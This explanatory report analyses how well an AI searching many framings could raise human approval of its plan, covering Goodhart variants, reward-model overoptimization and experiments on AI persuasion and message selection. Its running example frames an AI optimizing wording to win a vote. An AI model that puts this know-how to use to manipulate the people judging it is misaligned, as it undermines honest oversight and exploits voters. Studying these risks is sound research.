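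### Regressional Goodhart

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind this. The winner's curse corresponds to one of these, *regressional* Goodhart, in which selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for the measure's noise. The paper's simple model adds normal noise to the true goal, as S = T + E does for framings.

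Manheim and Garrabrant say that regressional Goodhart cannot be avoided, whereas *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as seemingly the easiest kind of Goodhart to beat, by using Bayes' rule. Both can be true, because a Bayesian correction fixes the forecast of how persuasive a framing will be, but the AI can still choose a framing that isn't the most persuasive.

In the normal model, a larger search never does worse on average than a smaller one. Gao and colleagues point out that if the true value falls as the score rises, the cause must be something outside that model.

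El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimizing the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur.

### Errors with heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Formally, e^(tx) · P(E > x) goes to infinity as x grows, for every t > 0. Bell curves have light tails.

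When true effects and errors both follow bell curves, a very high score most likely comes from a good true effect combined with an error that happens to raise the score, because an extreme value of either one alone would be much less probable. If only the errors have heavy tails, the most likely source is an ordinary true effect with one very large error.

The table compares real gains, in points, for the two cases in the running example. The heavy-tailed errors follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which looks like a bell curve with much fatter tails. Both kinds of error have the same standard deviation, so the predictor's accuracy is 0.5 in both columns.

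| Candidates (N) | Bell-curve errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 0.3 |

With heavy-tailed errors, the gain peaks at about 1.8 points with around 20 candidates and then declines, so two predictors with the same accuracy can give a searcher very different amounts of influence. At 10,000 candidates, the highest score is typically around 50 points, which would put approval at 95%, a figure that a sensible searcher would distrust. Candidates that score about 6 points have the highest average true effect, at 2.0 points, so Armstrong's suggestion of taking a good enough candidate instead of the highest scorer would work better here.

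Kwa and colleagues prove the general result. If errors are independent of true effects and have sufficiently heavier tails, the average true effect of the selected candidates returns to that of an unselected one as the required score rises. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, although the searcher loses only the benefit of searching. Under independence, selecting for a high score can't do worse on average than choosing at random, because a better true effect always makes a high score at least as likely. They also prove that if the errors have light enough tails and true effects have no upper limit, the average true effect grows without bound. Approval has an upper limit, so in a vote with such light-tailed errors, more search keeps helping until approval nears that limit.

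To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues used two open-source reward models to score 30,000 sequences of random text. They also used one of the models to score 16,000 sequences written by a chatbot. The scores mostly looked like bell curves, though one model's scores on random text were ambiguous. Light-tailed scores like these suggest light-tailed errors. But the researchers could sample only a tiny share of all possible texts, and they expect that real errors are not independent of true quality.

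### Candidates unlike the training data

Manheim and Garrabrant call a second mechanism *extremal* Goodhart. Selection pushes towards extreme cases, where the measure may no longer relate to the goal as it did in ordinary cases. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation.

Suppose that repeating a plan's main benefit one extra time in a proposal raises approval by 1.5 points, and two extra times raises it by 2 points in total. More repetition than that annoys readers, and six extra repetitions lower approval by 6 points overall. If the training data contain no proposals with more than two extra repetitions, a predictor could reasonably learn that each one adds about 1 point. It would then predict a 6-point gain from six repetitions, which is 12 points too high. The predictor would look accurate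 in any test on ordinary proposals, and the error would appear only after a search had found the proposal with six.

In this example, the predictor's model is too simple for the full range of cases. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe changes of regime, in which even a model that is correct for the observed range fails outside it. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speeds it was designed for.

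Gao and colleagues made the best-known measurement of a search that backfires, using language models from the GPT-3 generation. Collecting enough human ratings would have been expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of answers. They then had a language model write many answers to each prompt and picked the one that the smaller reward model scored highest. As they searched more answers, the gold score of the chosen answer first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

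A simple formula described the gold score, measured relative to the average answer:

gold score = d · (α − β·d)

Here α and β are constants for a given reward model, and d measures how far the selected answers are from what the language model would normally write. For a search over N answers, d = √(ln N − (N−1)/N). The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Since d is about 1.2 for 10 answers, 1.9 for 100 and 2.9 for 10,000, the score declines slowly as N grows. The researchers chose the formula after seeing searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

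Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, although models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. When the researchers optimized the language model directly with reinforcement learning, the gold score again rose and then fell.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the search reaches answers unlike those the reward models were trained on. Their experiments don't isolate this cause. Kwa and colleagues note that light-tailed, independent errors would have produced no decline, and think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on true quality. For example, the features that earn an answer an undeserved high score may also make it worse. They also acknowledge that the reward models in the 2022 study may have had heavy-tailed errors.

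Heavy-tailed prediction errors that are independent of the framings' true effects can at most reduce the gain from searching to zero. But if the predictor gives higher scores to features people dislike, the search can select a framing that is less persuasive than average.

### Replacing a text that is already good

A larger search can also backfire with ordinary bell-curve errors if the searcher already has a good text and replaces it whenever a candidate scores higher. Suppose the authors' wording is 3 points better than every candidate, and the predictor scores it correctly, but its errors on the candidates have a standard deviation of 2 points. With one candidate, the searcher wrongly replaces the authors' wording about 7% of the time. With 10 candidates this happens half the time, and with 100 it is almost certain. If some candidates were truly better, a large enough search could still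 improve the text, but here each additional candidate only adds another chance of a mistake.

The same problem arose in Hu and Tang's experiments. In the main experiment, a model rewrote its instruction four ways in each of 20 rounds, tested the rewrites on a fixed set of 16, 64 or 256 questions, and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. Besides the question-classification and math tasks, the models classified messages from bank customers. Hu and Tang specified their hypotheses in advance, ran each condition eight times, and measured the real accuracy of the final instructions on 600 separate questions.

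With 16 test questions, the final score exceeded the instruction's accuracy on the separate questions by 13 to 20 percentage points, depending on the task and model. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The models classifying bank messages with 16 test questions appeared to improve by 12.5 points, but their real accuracy fell by 0.6 points, a drop that could easily be chance. More test questions also led to better instructions on the question-classification task. The smaller of two models gained 24.2 points with 256 test questions and 13.7 with 16, and the larger gained 20.4 and 14.0. More test questions had no clear benefit on math problems.

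The normal model predicted the overstatement well on average for rewrites that a model accepted in the first round, when no earlier decision had used the test questions. The figures are in percentage points.

| Test questions | Observed overstatement | Predicted overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.1 | 9.0 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| 256 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

The averages hide large errors in the formula's predictions. With 16 questions, the formula predicted that the smaller model's overstatement on question classification would be 5.9 points, but it was 1.9. On bank messages, the formula predicted 7.0 points, and the overstatement was 12.9. Each figure comes from only four to six accepted rewrites.

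Reusing the same test questions in every round let the overstatement of the current instruction's score accumulate. With 16 questions, it rose from an average of 7.6 points in the first three rounds to 13.6 in the last ten. But each further replacement added less to it than the formula predicted for new questions, 5.2 points instead of 9.7, possibly because an instruction with a lucky score is hard to beat, so the model rejects more rewrites. This can block real improvements, but it also protects against bad replacements, and most rewrites after the first round were harmful. In a small test with three runs per condition, drawing 64 new questions each round led to twice as many replacements than reusing the same ones did, and a smaller final gain, 14.4 points instead of 21.3.

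A more intensive search over the same questions produced a larger overstatement than the formula predicts. Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, a program that improves instructions by having a language model reflect on its failures. In one comparison with 16 questions, GEPA tried about 91 instructions, and its scores overstated the gain on question classification by 26.5 points, compared with the 14.1 the formula predicted. When GEPA started from instructions that were already good, its scores showed gains of 25 points on both classification tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1.

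A searcher who repeatedly edits the winning framing and scores each version with the same predictor has a similar problem. That framing's score may already be too high, and the next edit can raise it further through the same error.

Neither Gao and colleagues nor Hu and Tang used human judges. Gao and colleagues' gold model shared its basic architecture with the predictors trained to imitate it, and the researchers warn that similarities between reward models may make their results less applicable to people. Every question in Hu and Tang's study had a correct answer. The two studies show that selection can produce large overstatements and that more search can reduce a true score, but they can't establish how many framings a searcher could try before human approval began to fall.

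## How well current models predict responses to wording

The gain from a search depends on how accurate the predictor is and how much the true effects vary. The running example used assumed values for both. Researchers have measured both in experiments, though mostly for messages that differ in more than wording.

### Seventy survey experiments

In a 2026 *Nature* study, the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues tested how well language models predict the results of social science experiments. They collected 70 survey experiments, which had measured 469 effects on 119,330 participants in nationally representative American samples. For each experiment, they described a range of American respondents to GPT-4, gave it the text each group of participants had seen, and asked how such people would answer. The predicted effect of a message was the difference between the average simulated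 answers with and without it.

In a study by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. A 2024 draft of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, put the correlation at 0.85 overall and 0.90 for experiments that were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was not simply recalling results. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, reanalyzed the final data and found a correlation of 0.81 across the 156 comparisons that had a hypothesis.

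These figures slightly understate accuracy, because the measured human effects contain sampling error. Correcting for this error raised the draft's correlation from 0.85 to 0.91. If GPT-4 predicted the effects of different framings of one proposal equally well, a searcher would lose only 9% of the gain possible with a perfect predictor.

Predictions this good can already help someone choose among messages. Bickley, a researcher at the Queensland University of Technology, says part of the study tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. He notes that a model that refuses to write such posts may still help someone pick the most effective ones from an existing set. He also reports that GPT-4's forecasts combined with human ones were more accurate than either alone, which suggests that the model and the people made partly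 different mistakes.

### Noise and exaggeration

According to Bickley, GPT-4 predicted effects around twice as large as the real ones, and the 2024 draft advised multiplying its predictions by 0.56. Most of that correction is due to something other than the winner's curse.

If the predictions were true effects plus random error, the best multiplier would be ρ², which is 0.83 for an accuracy of ρ = 0.91. For the best multiplier to be 0.56, the predictions must also be too large overall. Let the score be S = c·(T + E), where T is the true effect, E is the random error and c is the overall exaggeration. The best multiplier is then ρ²/c, so c = 0.83/0.56 ≈ 1.5.

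In their reanalysis, Shao and colleagues measured how much GPT-4's predictions reduced the average squared error compared with predicting that no message has any effect. The raw predictions reduced it by only 10%. After the researchers multiplied every prediction by the same factor, estimated from the other experiments in the archive, the reduction was 66%. Those two percentages imply a factor of about 0.52, close to the draft's 0.56.

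If a model exaggerates the effect of every framing, its forecast of the vote will be wrong, but its choice of framing won't change. Such exaggeration is common among language models. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) repeated 156 psychology experiments using GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 to simulate the participants. The models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects, but the effects were consistently larger than in the original studies.

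Models don't always overestimate effects, though. Shao and colleagues tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on two experiments that told people how many others support action on climate change. The information shifted people's beliefs about the norm by 0.35 standard deviations, but simulated respondents' beliefs by only 0.07. For intentions to talk about climate change, they found no sign that the model overestimated the effect. A searcher that applied GPT-4's factor of 0.56 to this model would have made the forecast of norm beliefs worse.

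### Why similar messages are harder to rank

The correlation of 0.91 was measured across experiments on many different topics. Some treatments had large effects and others had almost none, so a model can achieve a high correlation by telling the two kinds apart. An AI searching for the most persuasive framing compares versions of one message, whose true effects are much closer together, so prediction errors of the same size would make its ranking less accurate.

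The normal model shows how much more. An accuracy of 0.91 means that the standard deviation of the errors is 0.46 times the spread of true effects in the archive. Suppose the errors stay that large while the candidates' spread is only a fraction k of the archive's. Then

ρ = k / √(k² + 0.46²)

| Candidates' spread relative to the archive's (k) | Accuracy (ρ) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 |
| 1/2 | 0.74 |
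| 1/4 | 0.48 |
| 1/10 | 0.21 |

This is probably too pessimistic, because GPT-4 may make some of the same errors for every message on a subject, and shared errors don't affect the ranking. The best evidence on how much this helps comes from *megastudies*, large experiments that test many interventions on the same outcome at once.

Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested predictions on 15 megastudies with 606 effects. The correlations were lower than in the 70 survey experiments but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. This drop would be expected if prediction errors don't shrink along with the spread of effects, though other differences between the two archives may have contributed. Ranking rewordings of a single page is likely to be even harder, because the interventions in a megastudy often rest on quite different ideas.

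A test on online arguments comes closer to the searcher's task. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues, 2026) uses discussions from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters give an award to replies that change their mind. The data set pairs each successful reply with an unsuccessful one from the same discussion that uses similar vocabulary, and the model must identify the successful one.

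The researchers first showed the models both replies at once, but this worked badly because they tended to prefer whichever came second. The researchers then had five models rate each reply separately from 1 to 10. Across 807 pairs, the higher-rated reply was the successful one 54% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. OpenAI's o3, a much more capable model, got 55.5%, slightly less than the small open model Llama-3.1-8B. Guiding the models through six persuasion strategies, such as attacking someone's reputation or oversimplifying, improved the results.

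We can convert these percentages into a rough accuracy. In the normal model, a predictor ranks a random pair correctly with probability

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

so 54% to 57% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1 to 0.2. But this is the correlation with one poster's reaction, which depends on that person as well as on the reply. The searcher in the running example needs to predict the average reaction of a large panel, which is less noisy. If the general persuasiveness of a reply explained only a quarter of the variation in how posters reacted, the accuracy for an average reader would be twice as high, or about 0.2 to 0.4. The pairs were also not random, since each contained one success and one failure, so the conversion is only approximate.

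### Realistic answers and inaccurate effects

A searcher without experimental results might instead check whether the simulated respondents answer like real people. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, show that this check can mislead. They used an experiment that assigned 59,508 people in 62 countries to a control group or one of 11 interventions about climate change, such as a message about the scientific consensus or an exercise in writing a letter to future generations. The outcomes were belief in climate change, support for climate policies and a task in which participants worked to have trees planted.

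Li and Ji simulated every participant with three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku). Each simulated person had a real participant's age, education, politics and other characteristics. They compared the models with two ordinary regressions fitted to human answers. Errors are in points on a 100-point scale.

| | Language models | Regressions |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in a person's answer | 24.3 to 26.1 | 23.0 to 23.7 |
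| Average error in an intervention's effect | 8.7 to 9.4 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

The models predicted answers nearly as well as the regressions did, but their errors in predicting effects were twice as large as the regressions' errors. Part of every error in the second row comes from the human data, because the researchers measured effects country by country and the average country had only about 80 participants in each group. These small samples inflate the regressions' errors too, so they can't explain the gap.

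A model can predict people's answers well but mispredict how a message changes them, because most of what determines a person's answer is unrelated to the message. For example, someone's politics predicts a good deal about their support for a carbon tax, so a model that has learned this relationship will produce plausible answers even if it can't predict the message's effect. Across countries, the correlation between errors in predicting answers and errors in predicting effects was only 0.10.

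Li and Ji compared the realism of several ways of prompting the models, using only people from the control group, as a searcher without experimental results would have to. The most realistic method, which gave the model examples of answers from similar participants, increased the error in predicted effects in 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome. For the tree-planting task, Claude's error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Another method had the model reason from a person's values to their beliefs and norms before answering. It reduced the error in 8 of the 9 combinations, to between 5.4 and 5.8 points overall, but its realism gave no consistent reason to choose it.

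In a small test of how predictions respond to edits, Li and Ji paraphrased the text of three interventions, removed its persuasive force or reversed it. GPT-4o-mini's predicted effects on belief and policy support generally moved in the right direction. For example, reversing the message about scientific consensus lowered the predicted effect on belief by about 4.5 points. Predictions for the tree-planting task showed no sensible pattern. Removing the persuasive force from the consensus message raised the prediction by 3.5 points, and reversing the message lowered it by 1.3.

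One reason may be that the models link attitudes and actions too closely. The correlation between belief and tree planting was 0.11 among the human participants, 0.39 among GPT-4o-mini's simulated participants, and 0.75 with the values-based prompt. Approving a plan in a vote is closer to stating an attitude than to doing tedious work for a cause, so an AI seeking approval has the easier of the two responses to predict. Larger and newer models, which Li and Ji did not test, may also do better.

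Small errors in predicted effects don't guarantee a useful ranking. When real effects are small, a predictor that scores every framing zero has small errors, but it can't help a searcher choose between framings. Shao and colleagues found that GPT-4's prediction matched the human effect to within 0.2 standard deviations, by a strict statistical test, in 58 of 156 comparisons. A predictor that always answers "no effect" would have passed in 42 of those 58, because many of the real effects were small. The other 16 passes show that GPT-4 does contain real information about responses, since noise alone would have produced about 1.6 such passes.

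### Choosing messages for smokers

*Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026) tested message selection directly, using data from 301 American smokers aged 18 to 30 who wanted to quit. Each had rated 10 messages, drawn at random from a set of 124, on a five-point scale for content quality and for how much the message would help with cravings and with quitting.

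A *digital twin* is a simulation of one particular person. Han and colleagues built one for each smoker by giving a language model the person's characteristics and seven of their ratings, then asked it to predict the other three. The best twins predicted the exact rating 45% to 49% of the time. Models that had the person's characteristics but no earlier ratings did so at most 39% of the time.

The study's conventional statistical models are a more revealing comparison for a searcher. They got 30% to 38% right using only the smoker's characteristics, with no information about the message. A language model that read the message was therefore hardly more accurate than a regression that couldn't tell messages apart. Most of the twins' advantage came from data on a person's ratings of other messages, which partly reflect who gives high ratings.

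Han and colleagues then used the twins' predicted ratings to select the top 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 messages. The selected messages had higher human ratings than a random selection, especially when the predictions came from Grok-4 or GPT-5. Their ratings were less than half a point below those of the messages people had rated highest, on the five-point scale, and the gap shrank as the selection grew.

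That gap is partly due to a winner's curse in the human ratings, which made the benchmark for the twins too high. Each message had about 24 ratings on average. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, a message's average rating has a standard error of about 0.2. Even if all 124 messages were equally good, the five with the highest averages would then appear about 0.4 points better than the rest.

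The twins' lead over random selection may be overstated as well. Some messages happened to reach smokers who rate everything generously. A twin that has learned this about its smoker will predict a high rating, and the smoker will give one, whatever the message's quality. The results show that a predictor can pick better-than-average messages from a fixed set, but they don't yield a reliable value for ρ. They also measure smokers' opinions of the messages, which may not match the messages' effects.

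### How much campaign advertisements differ

The best evidence on how much messages differ in persuasiveness comes from American elections. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyzes every candidate advertisement test that met its criteria from Swayable, a company that tests videos for Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns. The tests comprise 146 experiments from the 2018 and 2020 elections, with 617 advertisements and over 500,000 respondents. Campaigns didn't choose which results the researchers saw, so the data don't overrepresent successes.

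In each experiment, some respondents watched a campaign advertisement and others an unrelated public service announcement. All then rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate, and the researchers converted these ratings to a 100-point scale. Sampling error made the measured effects vary more than the true ones, so the researchers estimated the variation in the true effects. The last column leaves out differences between experiments, which makes it the closest equivalent to σ_T. "Down-ballot" races are for offices below the presidency.

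| Elections | Average effect | Spread of true effects | Spread within an experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 down-ballot | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 2020 down-ballot | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2020 presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The spread of 2 points in the running example is larger than any of these estimates. If the spread equaled the 2020 presidential estimate, even a perfect predictor choosing among 10,000 advertisements would gain only about 1.3 points. But the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the spread within a 2018 experiment is 0.75 to 1.8 points, and the interval for down-ballot races in 2020 includes zero.

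Small differences between advertisements can still matter a lot to a campaign. The standard deviation of the advertisements' effects was about half the average effect, so an advertisement one standard deviation better than average makes the same budget about 50% more effective. Hewitt and colleagues simulated a typical Senate campaign and found that it should spend 10% to 13% of its media budget on finding out which advertisements work.

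Testing advertisements is useful because their effects are so hard to predict. Research assistants had coded the advertisements for features that academics or campaign consultants consider important, such as a negative tone, an appeal to anger, a cited fact or an ordinary person as the speaker. Hewitt and colleagues checked 39 relationships between a feature and an outcome. Only one was statistically significant and had the same direction in every set of elections where they could test it: pushier advertisements made the candidate more popular in both sets of 2020 races, but had no such consistent effect on vote choice.

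Together, the main features explained between 0% and 32% of the variation in effects on vote choice, depending on the election. The square root of that share is the correlation between predicted and actual effects, so a predictor based on these features would have an accuracy of at most 0.57. Even that is too high, because the researchers fitted the relationships to the same advertisements they were explaining. Rules learned in 2018 would have done worse in 2020, when many of them no longer held. A language model given the whole advertisement could pick up on more than the assistants recorded, but it would face the same problem if what persuades voters changes from one election to the next.

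### Plausible values for accuracy and spread

None of these studies measured accuracy or spread for thousands of rewordings of the same facts, so any range for the running example is an estimate.

An accuracy of 0.2 to 0.6 seems defensible. The arguments from Change My View suggest the lower part of this range, and the best fit for campaign advertisements is near the top. The survey experiments gave 0.91, but for a much easier comparison. Most of the tests used models from 2023 to 2025. The strongest models of late 2026 may be more accurate, and so may models fine-tuned on past experiments, as in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025). But o3's result suggests that a model can become much better at reasoning without becoming better at judging which of two similar texts will persuade someone.

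A reasonable range for the spread is 0.3 to 2 points. Advertisements differ in content as well as wording, which suggests that rewordings would vary less than the 0.3 to 1.3 points measured within experiments. But many voters have firm loyalties, so a panel judging an unfamiliar plan might be easier to sway. The effect in the disease problem nearly vanished in Gaines's version, which shows how much a question's susceptibility to wording can vary.

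The table gives the real gain in points for the two ends of these ranges and a case in between.

| Case | Accuracy (ρ) | Spread (σ_T) | 100 candidates | 10,000 candidates | 10,000 candidates, perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 1.2 |
| Middle | 0.4 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| High | 0.6 | 2 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 7.7 |

The earlier calculations, which used an accuracy of 0.5 and a spread of 2 points, were therefore near the favorable end of the range for the searcher. In the middle case, searching 10,000 framings could decide a vote within about 1.5 points of passing, but the plan in the running example needs 5 points. Even in the high case, the winning framing falls slightly short of 5 points on average. These figures also assume that prediction errors follow a bell curve and that the predictor has no blind spots. If either assumption is wrong, the gain from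 a large search could be smaller.

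## What happened when people saw the messages a predictor chose

The estimates so far combine an accuracy from one study with a spread from another. A more direct test shows new people the messages a predictor chose and compares their responses with those of people who saw unselected messages. The difference is the actual gain from selection, however large the predictor's errors are, because the new people's answers weren't used to choose the messages.

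*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest known test of this kind. Its three experiments included 76,977 British adults, most of whom talked with a language model that tried to persuade them of a political position. They rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference between these people's final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

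### The best of 12 or 20 replies

The predictor was a reward model, a version of GPT-4o that the researchers fine-tuned on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment. They cut each conversation off at every turn and trained the model to predict from each partial conversation how persuasive the whole one would be. To reduce overfitting, they also trained it to predict the person's next message and ratings of the conversation.

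In the second and third experiments, a language model wrote 12 or 20 candidate replies at each turn, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score. Other participants, assigned at random, talked to the same language models without this selection. The table shows how many points of persuasion the selection added. The open models were two sizes of Meta's Llama, which the researchers had trained for ordinary conversation. The developer-trained models, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, had extensive training from their own companies.

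| Models | Candidates per turn | Participants | Gain from selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, second experiment | 12 | about 19,900 | 2.32 |
| Developer-trained, second experiment | 12 | about 4,200 | −0.08 |
| Developer-trained, third experiment | 20 | about 18,400 | 0.80 |

The gain for open models was large compared with the 7.3 points of persuasion they achieved without the reward model. Selection raised the smaller Llama from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the level of an August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

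For developer-trained models, a true gain of 0.6 or 0.7 points would fit both experiments, even though their results appear to disagree. The reported p-values imply a margin of error of about 0.9 points in the second experiment and 0.5 points in the third. The researchers' combined estimate of the gain is 0.63 points, compared with 9.8 points of persuasion without selection.

### Less variation to choose from

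Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the developer-trained models gained less because their replies were more alike, which corresponds to a smaller spread σ_T in the formula for real gain, ρ·σ_T·κ_N.

Halving the spread cuts the gain by between half and three-quarters, because a smaller spread can also lower accuracy. The gain in the third experiment was about 30% of the gain for open models, after adjusting for the different numbers of candidates. A smaller spread would explain this difference if the developer-trained models' replies had between 30% and 55% of the open models' spread, depending on how large the prediction errors were.

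In their supplement, Hackenburg and colleagues compare how much the reward model's scores varied across each language model's replies. This is only indirect evidence of how much the true effects varied, because errors also make the scores vary. The reward model may also have ranked the more polished replies less accurately, which would reduce the gain in the same way.

This matters for an AI that writes its own candidates. A stronger writer may produce better texts on average but a narrower range of them, so searching through them adds less.

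### Why the result does not reveal the accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues give no accuracy figure for the reward model when they describe how they trained it. We can't infer its accuracy from the gain either, because the gain depends on accuracy multiplied by how much the replies vary in persuasiveness. A poor predictor choosing among replies that vary widely can produce as large a gain as a good predictor choosing among similar ones.

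Repeated selection makes the calculation harder still. The conversations lasted seven turns on average, so the reward model made about seven choices per person, and each choice affected what the person said next. If we assume for simplicity that the seven choices contributed equally and their effects added up, each contributed about 0.33 points for the open models. The best of 12 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, so accuracy times spread would be about 0.20 points per turn. That could mean an accuracy of 0.2 and a spread of 1 point, or an accuracy of 0.6 and a spread of a third of a point.

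If we instead treat the whole conversation as one choice among 12 texts, accuracy times spread comes to 1.42 points. The two assumptions lead to very different forecasts for a search through 10,000 versions of a single text:

| Models | Seven equal choices | One choice |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.8 | 5.5 |
| Developer-trained, third experiment | 0.2 | 1.7 |

These figures are real gains, in points, and they assume that the bell curve holds far beyond the 12 or 20 candidates tested. They cover most of the range that the separate estimates of accuracy and spread had already suggested, so the experiment does little to narrow it. With a written proposal, however, the searcher chooses only once per reader, so the lower figures are more relevant. A conversation with GPT-4o also moved opinion by 2.9 points more than a 200-word message from it, which moved opinion by 6.1 points.

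The design also limited what the reward model could choose. The researchers gave the language model one of eight instructions at random in each conversation, such as to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values or present facts and evidence. All candidate replies in a conversation followed the same instruction, so the reward model could not switch to a better strategy. The instruction to present facts and evidence produced 10.6 points of persuasion, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore consider their result a likely lower bound on what such a reward model could achieve.

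Information about the individual judge added little. In some conversations, the language model or the reward model received the judge's initial opinion and their reasons for it, and sometimes also their age, education and party. Personalization added 0.43 points on average across all methods, and no method added more than 1 point.

### Copying the most successful conversations

The researchers also used the data from the first experiment in a second way, training the open models to imitate 9,270 conversations that had apparently gone especially well. To select these, they excluded conversations with the weakest language models, then predicted each person's final opinion from their initial opinion and background, and kept the quarter of conversations in which people had moved furthest beyond the prediction. Imitating these conversations added only 0.26 points, which could easily be chance.

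The winner's curse is a likely explanation, though the researchers don't propose it. Each conversation had one participant, and people's final opinions vary for many reasons besides what the AI wrote. The study's margins of error imply that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 16 points even after accounting for initial opinions. If the conversations' true effects had a standard deviation of 3 points, the top quarter of conversations would look about 20 points better than average but would really be only 0.7 points better. A model that imitated them perfectly would gain at most 0.7 points.

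The reward model was trained on equally noisy outcomes and still produced a clear gain with the same open models. Its training didn't require classifying any one conversation as a success. It fit patterns across 56,283 conversations, where errors specific to one participant tend to cancel out, and then applied those patterns to replies that no participant had yet seen.

### The most persuasive combination

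Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive an AI could be if it combined the best language model, instruction, training method and use of personal data. Reporting the result of the top-scoring combination would have been subject to the winner's curse. The third experiment alone had 128 combinations, with an average of about 144 conversations each. Even if all of them were equally persuasive, the best would appear about 3.5 points better than average by luck.

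They avoided this with *cross-fitting*, which keeps each person's answers out of the prediction used to select that person's conversation. The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the conversations into several parts.
2. For each part, fit a predictive model to all the *other* parts, and use it to predict how persuasive the conversations in this part were.
3. Select the conversations with the highest predictions, in this case the top 500.
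4. Report how much the people in those 500 conversations were actually persuaded.

A participant who changed their mind for unrelated reasons can't push their conversation into the top 500, because the model that scored it was not given their answer. The predictions may still be too high, but the researchers report people's observed responses instead. This also avoids the shared-bias problem that Bastani and colleagues described.

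The 500 conversations had an average effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for all conversations. With so few conversations, the margin of error is about 1.5 points. Among people who initially disagreed with the position, the averages were 26.5 and 15.2 points.

Most of this improvement seems to come from the choice of model and strategy. In the third experiment, GPT-4.5 and the newer of two GPT-4o versions each averaged about 15.5 points when instructed to present facts and evidence, with or without the reward model. A searcher that knew the best model and strategy would already have most of the benefit, and experiments on people can identify both without a predictor that ranks individual texts.

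### Sales pitches trained on simulated customers

In the next test, the predictor was a panel of twenty customers simulated by GPT-4o mini. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had small language models write two sales pitches for each of 1,024 electronics products listed on Amazon. Each simulated customer read both pitches and chose one. El and Zou then trained the writing model on the pitch that the majority preferred and, in one version, also on the customers' stated reasons.

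The improvement carried over to people, even though the panel of simulated customers was not a realistic sample of shoppers (one example persona is Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*). On 1,024 products not used in training, simulated customers preferred the trained Llama model's pitch to the original model's 55.9% of the time. Human participants preferred it in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%.

The predicted gain did not appear to shrink at all, but the simulated figure did not come from selecting the pitches that scored well. At the test stage, the trained model wrote just one pitch for each new product, so luck in the simulated customers' earlier choices could not raise the result. The winner's curse would have applied if El and Zou had instead reported how strongly the simulated customers preferred the winning pitches in the training data.

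Training also averages over many products. A simulated customer may choose a poor pitch for a phone case because of a quirk of wording, but the same quirk is unlikely to recur across a thousand products, so the writing model mostly learns features that simulated customers choose repeatedly. The selection was mild too. The better of two draws is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.85 for the best of 10,000.

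Testing on new products would not reveal an error that the simulated customers make consistently, such as overrating enthusiastic language, because they would make it on every product. Only the human test could reveal such an error. Its results show no sign of a large one, but they are too imprecise to rule out a moderate one.

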